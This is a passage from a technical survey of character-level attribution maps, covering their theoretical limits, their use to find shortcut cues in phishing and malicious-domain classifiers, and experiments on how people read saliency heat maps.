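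Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by further training the models to be uncertain about such remnants. The average remnant on the reading task grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on normal questions barely changed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this idea into its definition of faithfulness, which requires an attribution to predict the effect of altering the input, using only the kinds of changes used in the model's training. A character-level classifier could meet the training requirement if characters in its training emails were randomly blanked. As with training on prefixes, this produces a new classifier and doesn't explain the old one.

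### A limit on what the scores can reveal

Better tests can't remove every difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution methods can do no better than guessing at certain questions. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, but plain gradients don't have both.

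Suppose a model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The output is 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the actual input, so completeness requires the score to be 0.5. But the output could still be rising as the input passes 1, or it could have peaked earlier and be falling. The score is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether a slight increase in the input would raise the output.

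The theorem extends this to any two kinds of behaviour near the input. Someone who sees only a feature's score must decide which kind the model has. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed probability of recognising the second kind when it is present, and specificity the same for the first kind. Then:

$$
\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}
$$

Ignoring the map and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

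The result assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, that the baseline lies outside the range in question, and that the class of possible models includes functions that bend freely between the two. Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition. The result concerns the worst case over all such models, so it doesn't show that a particular trained network will be misread. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight real datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted whether a feature mattered locally, and in which direction it pushed the output, about as well as guessing. Plain gradients could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

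The theorem doesn't apply directly to characters. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to hold for discrete features with more than a few values, but an entry of a one-hot vector has only two, 0 and 1, and the usual baseline is 0. Learned embeddings can vary continuously, but a writer can't change a character by a small amount. Even so, a high score for a character, measured against a blank baseline, doesn't show what would happen if a spammer replaced that character with another.

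*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar gap in a language model. The study scored 116 of the model's internal features, then altered them and measured the effects. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, but did not reliably correlate with their direction.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which is that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features tend to occur together. The program Lean has checked the proof. In English, for example, "q" is nearly always followed by "u", so one classifier may rely on the "q" and an equally accurate one on the "u". A faithful ranking must then put "q" first for one classifier and "u" first for the other, so it can't be stable across the two. A map can still be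 right about one trained classifier, but retraining may change the map even if accuracy stays the same.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs to find out. For a 1,500-character email and an alphabet of 95 symbols, trying every single-character replacement takes 141,000 runs. Using an attribution map to choose a few dozen characters and testing replacements only for those takes far fewer runs, but it will miss any important character that the map does not highlight.

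## Character maps in phishing and domain-name classifiers

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering an input and measuring the response. Such tests are especially important for security classifiers because attackers choose the characters in their phishing emails and malware, so they may be able to use any shortcut the classifier learns to avoid detection. A character map can help researchers find possible shortcuts, but they need a test to confirm them.

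### A phishing detector for web browsers

Chiper and Ionescu wanted a phishing detector small enough to run in a browser on an ordinary laptop. They collected 227,973 emails from 11 public sources, 108,032 of them labelled phishing. They trained three character-level networks: a convolutional network, a network of gated recurrent units (GRUs), and a bidirectional LSTM.

They also tested the networks on phishing emails in which a program had made small spelling changes, affecting up to 10 percent of the characters. Finally, they added altered copies of 40 percent of the phishing emails to the training set and retrained the networks. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

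| Network | Ordinary test emails | Altered test emails | Altered test emails, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 93.7 | 91.3 | 95.2 |
| GRU | 97.7 | 96.0 | 98.6 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 96.6 | 96.0 | 98.1 |

The first row is doubtful because the paper reports a recall of 75.8 percent for the convolutional network on ordinary emails, which differs from the accuracy in the table. This recall is averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size, so by definition it should equal the accuracy. The GRU's lead over the LSTM is also weak evidence that its design is better, because the researchers limited the LSTM to about 20,000 weights to reduce training time, while the GRU network has 49,700.

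After retraining, all three networks did better on altered emails than they had originally done on ordinary ones. Chiper and Ionescu take this as a gain in robustness. But they altered only phishing emails, both in training and in testing, so odd spelling became a sign of phishing. A network that learned to treat misspelled emails as phishing would do well on this test but would also flag legitimate emails with typos. Making the same changes to legitimate emails would show how much of the gain comes from this shortcut.

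The sources of the emails may also provide cues unrelated to phishing. Three of the 11 sources contain only phishing emails, so any feature peculiar to them predicts the label. *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025), which describes another multi-source collection, warns that labels can mean different things in different datasets. About 74 percent of Chiper and Ionescu's "phishing" emails come from collections assembled for spam research. One of their published maps shows an email offering more than $10,000 a week, with a phone number to call, which many people would call spam rather than phishing.

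### Grad-CAM over characters

Chiper and Ionescu drew their maps with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), a method from image recognition. It scores the positions of a layer inside the network, not the input itself. They used the recurrent layer's sequence of hidden states for the GRU and the LSTM, and the last convolutional block for the convolutional network.

Write $A_{t,k}$ for the value of feature channel $k$ at position $t$, which in a recurrent layer is one entry of the hidden state. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score $z_c$ over all $T$ positions, which gives one weight per channel. It then uses these weights to add up the channels at each position, and replaces negative totals with zero:

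$$
\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{t,k}}, \qquad L_t = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_{t,k}\Big)
$$

The formula becomes much simpler for the two recurrent networks, because their classification head averages the hidden states and applies a linear layer. The gradient for channel $k$ is then $v_{c,k}/T$ at every position, where $v_c$ holds the head's weights for class $c$, and the score is:

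$$
L_t = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{v_c \cdot h_t}{T}\Big)
$$

Each position's score is its term in the logit, with negative terms removed. The gradient passes only through the head, so saturated gates and vanishing gradients don't distort the scores as they do in other gradient maps. Before the negative terms are removed, the scores add up exactly to the logit minus its constant.

The visible characters may account for only part of that sum. The networks pad short emails to 1,500 positions, so unless the program excludes padding from the average, 1,200 of the terms for a 300-character email come from padding.

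### Missing evidence against phishing

Removing the negative terms can produce identical maps for emails that the classifier labels differently. Suppose three passages of one email add +0.5, +0.4 and −0.1 to the phishing logit, and three passages of another add +0.5, +0.4 and −1.2. The totals are 0.8 and −0.3. If the logit for "legitimate" is 0 for both emails, the classifier labels the first phishing and the second legitimate, but both maps show only +0.5 and +0.4.

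A red passage may even lower the probability of phishing, for example if it adds 0.3 to the phishing logit and 0.5 to the other one. Colouring the difference between these two contributions, with one colour for each sign, would solve both problems with negligible extra computation.

The missing evidence matters most when a classifier raises a false alarm. One published map shows a legitimate email that a network labelled as phishing. The email contains program code, and Chiper and Ionescu attribute the mistake to its many symbols, capitalised terms and irregular patterns. The map can't show whether the network found no signs that the email was legitimate, or found some that were outweighed.

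False alarms would be common in practice. According to *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026), phishing makes up roughly 1 percent of real incoming traffic. If the LSTM misclassified about 3.4 percent of each class, then among 10,000 emails it would flag about 97 of the 100 phishing emails and 334 legitimate ones. More than three-quarters of the maps of flagged emails would then be of legitimate emails.

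*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) keeps the positive and negative signs in its explanations. It compares explanations of one phishing email with those of two altered versions, using DistilBERT, a small transformer. For the original email, the standard model's explanations highlight words such as "identity", "unauthorized" and "account". These explanations change markedly when the email is altered, while those of a model trained to be more robust change less. This stability is desirable only if the basis for the model's prediction also stayed the same, because a faithful map must change when that basis does.

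### Colours that describe the surrounding text

The score at position $t$ comes from the hidden state $h_t$, so it reflects the surrounding text as well as the character at $t$. Suppose a cell's value rises at a dollar sign and stays high for the next 40 characters, and the head turns high values of that cell into a higher phishing score. The map colours all 41 characters red, which correctly shows that each of the 41 hidden states contributed to the average. But the dollar sign caused all of those contributions, and replacing one of the other 40 characters might change nothing.

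The convolutional network is more local. Its three layers have detectors 5, 3 and 1 characters wide, so without pooling each value comes from a window of seven characters. The whole email still has some influence, because the network rescales its channels according to their averages over the text.

Chiper and Ionescu report that their maps of phishing emails highlight web addresses, HTML tags, some capitalised words such as "CLICK HERE", and manipulative language. They judged the maps by eye and did not edit the highlighted characters. The HTML tags are worth testing because they could indicate which archive an email came from if some archives kept them and others removed them. Removing the tags from all the test emails would show whether the classifier relies on them. Training on ten archives and testing on the eleventh would show how much it relies on differences between archives in general.

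### Detecting generated domain names

Researchers studying malicious domain names have gone further in testing what the maps suggest. Malware often needs to contact a server that controls it. Defenders could easily block a fixed address, so many kinds of malware use a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which produces large numbers of names from a shared starting value. The attacker registers a few of these names, and the malware tries them all until one works.

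In *Predicting Domain Generation Algorithms with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, Woodbridge, Anderson and colleagues (2016) introduced the first LSTM that detects malware-generated domain names from their characters alone. It has 128 memory cells and classifies a name from the last hidden state. They trained it on the domain names of the million most popular websites and about 750,000 generated names from 30 malware families. It detected 90 percent of generated names while flagging one legitimate name in 10,000.

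They also drew cell maps in the style of Karpathy and colleagues. One cell's value seemed to grow with the length of the name and drop partway at dots and hyphens. Another rose during long random sequences of letters and digits. They found no clear function for most cells and noted that the cells were harder to interpret than those of language models. This fits the expectation that classifiers develop fewer interpretable cells.

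The classifier detected every name from the Beebone family in the main test. In a further experiment that left the ten smallest families, including Beebone, out of training, it missed all 210 Beebone names. These names share a rigid structure that includes the word "backdates", which the network could recognise only after training on examples.

Using popular websites as the legitimate names creates another problem. They are registered, whereas most generated names are not, so a classifier may learn differences that have little to do with malware. In *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* (2020), Drichel, Schüppen and colleagues avoided this by taking legitimate names from failed lookups on real networks, many of them caused by typing errors. They compared Woodbridge and colleagues' LSTM with convolutional networks on the same data. They kept the whole name, including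 endings such as ".com", partly because accuracy fell without the endings.

The older pairing is still in use. *Command & Control (C2) Traffic Detection Via Algorithm Generated Domain (Dga) Classification* (2025) trains an LSTM on 50,000 popular sites and 50,000 generated names. In *Down to earth! Guidelines for DGA-based Malware Detection*, Cebere, Flueren and colleagues (2024) checked 38 papers in this field against nine common assumptions and concluded that most of the methods have a fragile basis.

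### Five shortcuts

In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) used attribution maps to find out what these classifiers had learned. They applied the maps to ResNets, convolutional networks in which some connections skip layers. They state that the shortcuts they found also work on Woodbridge and colleagues' LSTM and on another convolutional network, but give no separate figures for these.

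The researchers trained and tested the classifiers on about 1.2 million names, half generated by 106 DGAs and half from failed lookups on a university network. The two-class ResNet had an accuracy of 99.86 percent. After comparing 20 attribution methods, the researchers chose five and computed maps for another 1.2 million names. A program grouped similar maps before the researchers inspected them, so the findings depended less on a few striking examples.

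Short strings made the methods harder to compare, because deleting a character also shortens the name, and the classifier used length as a feature. Replacing the character with a padding symbol keeps the length but produces an input unlike any in training. Integrated gradients did best with deletion, and a network modified to be easier to explain did best with replacement.

The maps led to five suspected shortcuts:

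| Suspected cue | Pattern in the training data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No generated name had more than 59 characters | Generate names of every possible length |
| Number of dots | The average was 7.12 in legitimate names and 1.08 in generated ones | Same experiment |
| "www." at the start | 3,382 legitimate names had it, against 183 generated ones | Add it to generated names |
| Ending, such as ".com" | 274 endings occurred only in legitimate names and 115 only in generated ones | Leave one malware family out of training |
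| Validity and origin | 7.64 percent of legitimate names were invalid, and no generated ones were | Retrain on valid, more varied names |

The dots show why a map needs interpretation. They were often among the highest-scoring characters, but Drichel and Meyer doubted that a dot mattered in itself and guessed that the network used dots to infer a name's length and number of parts. To check, they varied the length of the names from a generator that normally produces 12 random characters and an ending. The share of names classified as legitimate jumped at lengths of 69, 133 and 197, where the rules for domain names require another dot. Between these jumps it fell, because the extra random characters gave the network more evidence of a DGA.

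Adding the prefix "www." to 585,907 generated names that the classifiers had detected made the classifiers miss 434,916 of them, or 74 percent. The prefix appears in well under 1 percent of the training names, so even a cue that is rare in the data can have a large effect.

The malware family Mirai uses domain names ending in "online", "support" and "tech". When the researchers left Mirai out of training, the classifiers labelled every "support" name legitimate and every "online" and "tech" name malicious, although the same algorithm generates the rest of the name whichever ending it uses. The maps for the "tech" names highlighted the last two letters. The ending "ch", Switzerland's country code, occurred in 2,063 malicious training names and only 51 legitimate ones, so the network had apparently treated "tech" partly as a Swiss address. Replacing those two letters would have tested this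 directly.

### Accuracy without the shortcuts

Drichel and Meyer then retrained the classifier on valid names, using each registered name ("example" in "www.example.com") only once, and removed the parts that an attacker can choose freely. The table shows the results in percent.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Generated names detected | Legitimate names flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
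| Valid, varied full names | 96.9 | 98.1 | 4.2 |
| Without endings | 95.4 | 97.9 | 7.1 |
| Without subdomains | 93.1 | 93.7 | 7.6 |
| Registered name only | 89.1 | 88.8 | 10.5 |

The error rate rose about 80-fold, from 0.14 to 10.9 percent. This also explains the earlier finding that removing endings and subdomains reduced accuracy, because the classifiers had partly relied on cues there that attackers can change.

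Not all of the drop comes from reliance on shortcuts. Endings and subdomains carry some real information, and Drichel and Meyer note that these biases are valid signals in the training data. The new test is also harder because each registered name occurs only once, so the classifier can't recognise a legitimate name from other addresses on the same site. Two malware families became completely undetectable. Drichel and Meyer therefore propose running the full and restricted classifiers side by side. If only the restricted one flags a name, someone may be exploiting a shortcut.

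Drichel and Meyer also tested a restricted classifier on a company network, 17 months after the university recordings it was trained on. It detected an average of 86 percent of each family's names and flagged 0.5 percent of the legitimate ones, which is good evidence that it had not just learned patterns specific to one network. But there were 311 million legitimate names, so it raised about 1.6 million false alarms, and they conclude that a single name is not enough to act on.

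### Testing a suspected shortcut

The "www." experiment shows how to turn a map into a test. The map suggests a cue, a count in the training data shows whether the cue predicts the label there, and an edit shows whether the trained classifier responds to it. If $D$ is the set of generated names that the classifier detects, the effect of an edit $e$ is the share of them that it then misses:

$$
F(e) = \frac{\text{number of names } x \text{ in } D \text{ for which } e(x) \text{ is classified as legitimate}}{\text{number of names in } D}
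$$

Here $F$ is 0.74, but besides adding the letters "www", the edit adds a dot and makes the name four characters longer, and the study had already identified dots and length as cues. A control edit $e_0$ could add a different three-letter prefix and a dot. If this control made the classifier miss 50 percent of the names, only 24 percentage points would be due to "www" itself. The difference $F(e) - F(e_0)$ therefore measures the particular cue better than $F(e)$ does.

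As with the sentiment unit, retraining without the cue, or on data where it is equally common in both classes, shows only how well a new classifier can perform. Investigating why a filter made a particular decision therefore requires the edit, and improving the filter requires both the edit and retraining. In a doctoral thesis, Gniewkowski proposes repeatedly auditing a classifier, measuring its weaknesses and improving it, with tests on data unlike the training set.

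Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) tested 32 kinds of attack on domain-name classifiers in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*. Nineteen of the attacks made unprotected classifiers miss nearly all generated names, but a new training method greatly improved robustness.

### Checks in newer studies

Recent security studies have used parts of this procedure. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) remove endings and the names of hosting platforms such as "blogspot" before training their transformer, because these are much more common in one class and the model could rely on that imbalance. They train on names from 2017 to 2019 and test on names from 2020 to 2025, including names from 83 malware families absent from the training data.

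A version that reads only characters reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.939, one that reads subwords reached 0.951, and the two combined reached 0.965. Three older detectors missed more generated names as the gap between training and testing grew, and retraining them on newer data helped only briefly. Lee and colleagues also examined the new model's false alarms, which include "hexieshaanxi", a legitimate Chinese name, and "jgpnis", an acronym for public transport in the Serbian city of Niš. Letter sequences that are unusual in English probably triggered these false alarms, and a test on many romanised names could confirm this.

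*Gravity Falls* (2026) tests existing detectors on domain names from phishing text messages. One detector, DGAD, correctly classified 91 percent of the random-looking names but less than 5 percent of the names in each of three groups built from recognisable words. This suggests it had learned to detect randomness rather than malicious names in general. *URL2Graph++* (2025) examines length by comparing legitimate and malicious web addresses and by testing its model on short malicious ones. It also tests the model on addresses with altered spelling.

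An attribution can also be specific to one dataset. Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom (2024) used SHAP to compare phishing classifiers that use measured features of web addresses instead of raw characters. They found that a feature's contribution often depended on the dataset, even when the datasets recorded the same features.

The "www" cue has reappeared as a deliberate rule in *PHISHREV+* (2026), which describes a system that can change a classifier's verdict from phishing to legitimate only if the address has "www". In the relevant part of its training data, 77.6 percent of phishing addresses lack the prefix, compared with 24.9 percent of legitimate ones. The paper says that phishing addresses are about 10.5 times more likely to lack it, but that figure is the odds ratio, and the ratio of the percentages is 3.1. The pattern is real in these data, but so was the one that Drichel and Meyer found,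 and the person who registers a phishing site chooses whether its address begins with "www".

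## How people read coloured text

Drichel and Meyer found shortcuts in their maps because they knew how the maps worked and tested what they suspected. Most people who see a heat map only look at it, and several experiments have measured how they interpret the colours. The text experiments assigned colours or scores to whole words and punctuation marks. No published experiment appears to have tested explanation maps that give the letters of one word different colours, so these results apply to character maps only by analogy.

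### Longer words look more important

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews. A random number generator set the colours, but the participants were shown them as the influence of each word on a sentiment classifier. For every sentence, participants rated how important one word had been to the model, from 1 to 7. Because a word's colour had no systematic connection with its length or meaning, any effect of length on the ratings had to come from the reader.

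Colour had by far the largest effect on how important people rated a word. Among words of the same colour, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. The researchers suspect that ratings rise at first because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings also increased gradually over the session, and they were lower for words in long sentences.

People also gave higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative meaning, which suggests that some of them partly rated how much each word mattered to them instead of what they were asked to rate. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. This habit is worrying when people check a character-level classifier, because a shortcut it has learned may consist of such marks.

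The effect of word length reappeared in a second experiment, where 25 German speakers rated words for a supposed fact-checking system, but it levelled off at about 15 letters. It appeared again in a third experiment, with 60 people and real integrated gradients scores instead of random ones. The other distortions were less consistent. For example, sentence length mattered in the first two experiments but not in the third.

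### The colours next door

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used the same rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a real model.

With random colours, a darker neighbour usually made a word look less important by contrast, except when the neighbour was to the left in the same phrase. For example, a dark "New" could make a moderately coloured "York" look more important. With the SHAP scores, right-hand neighbours in the same phrase produced both effects, so the direction of the influence is not settled.

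These effects are small. The researchers report an F statistic for each factor, which measures how clearly the factor affects the ratings, not by how many points. In the random-colour experiment, F was 581 for the word's own colour, 16 for word length and at most 1.5 for a neighbour's colour.

The letters of a word belong together even more closely than "New" and "York". If readers also associate one letter's colour with its neighbours, a single dark letter could make a whole word look important. Nobody has tested this with explanation maps, but research on reading gives some reason to expect it. *On the Role of Color in Reading and Comprehension Tasks* compared texts in which the colour changed with every word, half-word, syllable or letter. How often the colour changed strongly affected reading time, errors and comprehension in both children and adults. *Universal Restrictions in Reading*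 describes a test in which French children look at made-up words printed in two colours, such as "ulbyre" with the first two letters in one colour and the rest in another. The test measures how often they see a letter at the border in the wrong colour.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

A person can read every colour correctly and still not understand the classifier. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output. Their text model, a bidirectional LSTM, classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 81 percent accuracy. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

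LIME, one of the five kinds of explanation, alters an input many times and fits a weighted sum to the model's responses. Participants saw the five words with the largest weights, along with the weights as numbers.

In the first test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the same predictions again. In the second test, they saw an input and its output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of inputs that the model got right and wrong, so participants could not succeed just by judging the reviews.

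Before seeing any explanations, participants predicted 62.7 percent of the text model's outputs correctly. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −8.6 to +10.6. None of the five methods produced a significant gain on text. In a second task, participants predicted whether a model, given a table of personal data, would put someone's income above $50,000. There, LIME raised accuracy by a statistically significant 11.3 points, from about 70.7 percent. Explanations can evidently help, and the interval for text is wide enough to include a useful gain.

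*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested 173 crowdworkers with classifiers that detect fake hotel reviews, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance. After guessing the classifier's output for a practice review, participants edited the review to make the classifier less confident, and watched the confidence and the highlights change as they typed. The test reviews had no highlights. The table gives the results for a classifier based on BERT, with the reductions in confidence in percentage points.

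| Help during practice | Outputs predicted correctly (%) | Drop in confidence, practice | Drop in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Weights of a simple imitator | 60.5 | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| The same, with a word list | 55.7 | 29.9 | 23.6 |

The researchers trained the imitator, a model that adds up one weight per word, to copy BERT's outputs. The word list contained the 20 words with the largest weights for each class.

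No kind of help significantly improved the predictions. But integrated gradients helped people find effective edits while the highlights were visible, and people with the word list kept most of their advantage after the help disappeared. Highlights on single reviews seem more useful for finding what to change than for learning how the classifier works.

People are also poor judges of whether a map has helped them. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, found that users rated LIME the most useful of three methods, although it made them worse at predicting the detectors' decisions. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which highlighted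 words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the highlights were random.

Written explanations have helped readers more than coloured text has. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict a language model's yes-or-no answers to altered versions of a question. People predicted more accurately when they could read the model's own explanation of its original answer. A written explanation can state a reason that also applies to the new question, whereas readers of coloured words have to work out the reason themselves.

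### Wrong maps and misread maps

If a map doesn't help people predict a classifier, either the map may be wrong or people may be misreading an accurate one. Write $a$ for a word's true contribution under some agreed definition, $m$ for the score on the map, and $r$ for what the reader takes the contribution to be. The reader's total error is then:

$$
r - a = (m - a) + (r - m)
$$

The first bracket is the error in the map and the second is the error in reading it. These errors can partly cancel, so a more faithful map can leave a reader worse informed. Suppose the true contribution is 0.5, the map shows 0.3, and the reader takes it for 0.45 because the word is long. The errors are −0.2 and +0.15, so the reader is only 0.05 too low. If someone corrects the map to 0.5 and the reader still adds 0.15, the reader is 0.15 too high.

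The rating experiments of Schuff and Jacovi concern only the second error, because they compare ratings with the displayed colours. Hase and Bansal's null result on text could come from either error.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people line graphs with a highlighted stretch and asked which of two classes an AI would choose. The AI was simulated, so the researchers knew exactly which stretch determined each answer. The highlight overlapped that stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group. Participants had 20 practice graphs with feedback and then 20 test graphs without it.

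Predictions were less accurate at 70 percent than at 100 percent, but no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Errors in the map therefore make predictions less accurate, though apparently not in proportion to the size of the errors.

Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted the AI's choices well above chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' own ratings correlated with their accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlights, so a confident reader of a flawed map may have learned little. The study used graphs so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. People reading an email have plenty of it, which could help them or, as with the red full stop, lead them to overrule the map.

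### From letter scores to word scores

A character heat map scores each letter separately, but readers see whole words. Judging how important a word was therefore means combining its letter scores, and if the program doesn't do this, readers will do it by eye. Different ways of combining the scores can give contradictory answers. The table applies four of them to three words in a phishing email. All the letter scores are invented, and positive scores count towards phishing.

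| Word and letter scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Total absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize": +0.6, −0.5, +0.1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "to": +0.15, +0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| "suspension": +0.05 for each of ten letters | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Each column ranks the three words in a different order. "Prize" is weak evidence for phishing by the sum and hardly matters by the mean. It is the strongest evidence of the three by the maximum, but the maximum leaves out the −0.5. It also ranks first by total absolute value, but that doesn't show whether it counted for or against phishing.

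Summing the letter scores in each word is the natural choice for methods whose letter scores add up to the class score, because the word scores then add up to it too. The sum favours long words, and in "prize" it hides two large effects that nearly cancel. Averaging removes the advantage of length but dilutes the score of a single decisive letter in a long word. With contextual decomposition, the program should instead score the whole word as one group.

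Adding up the values for a word's letters makes no sense for cell maps or running class probabilities. A running probability of 0.9 at each of five letters would add up to 4.5, but a probability can't exceed 1. The value after the last letter is a better summary because it shows the network's state once it has processed the whole word.

Any grouping also loses the detail that makes character maps worth drawing. A map of whole words can't single out the "1" in "log1n", or the "ch" in "tech" that Drichel and Meyer's classifiers apparently used. A double space isn't part of any word, so a program that colours only words would hide that shortcut completely. A long web address may count as a single word even if only two of its characters matter.

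### Bars, numbers and grouped spans

In their third experiment, Schuff and colleagues also compared two alternatives with ordinary colouring. Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences in each display.

The first alternative replaced the colours with a bar chart. Every word had the same space for its bar, with 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top, which removed the effect of word length. For characters, bars would also make a score on a blank space as easy to see as one on a letter, but an email of 1,500 characters would need 1,500 bars. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), which is about news articles, notes that bars let readers judge size accurately but are hard to interpret without reference points.

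The second alternative kept the colours but used the ratings from the first experiment to darken words that people tend to underrate and lighten those they tend to overrate. This removed the upward drift over the session but replaced the old effect of word length with a different one that was just as distorting. Most of the other distortions remained in both displays.

Printing the weights as numbers might help readers, though this remains untested. Hase and Bansal's participants saw LIME's weights as numbers, but no group saw the same weights as colours, so we can't tell from their experiment which format works better.

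Some evidence supports grouping words into longer spans. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people choose which spans receive a score, such as "signature and only dish" in a restaurant review. The tool then plots how the model's output changes as it removes the highest-scoring spans, so users can check whether a tidier map still fits the model. Ten people made maps with the tool, and four experts compared some of these with maps from two automatic methods, choosing the human-grouped map as the most helpful in 64 percent of comparisons. This result measures plausibility in a very small group, and the study did not test whether the maps improved anyone's predictions.

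In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini, rather than human readers, predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage. Telling it which sentence had most influenced a model's answer to an earlier question raised its accuracy by an average of 13.8 percentage points. Naming the most influential word made almost no difference, and naming three words helped only slightly. A single letter carries even less context than a word, so this result is discouraging for character maps, though it may not hold for people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanations they are given, and their scores then show little about how useful the explanations would be to people.
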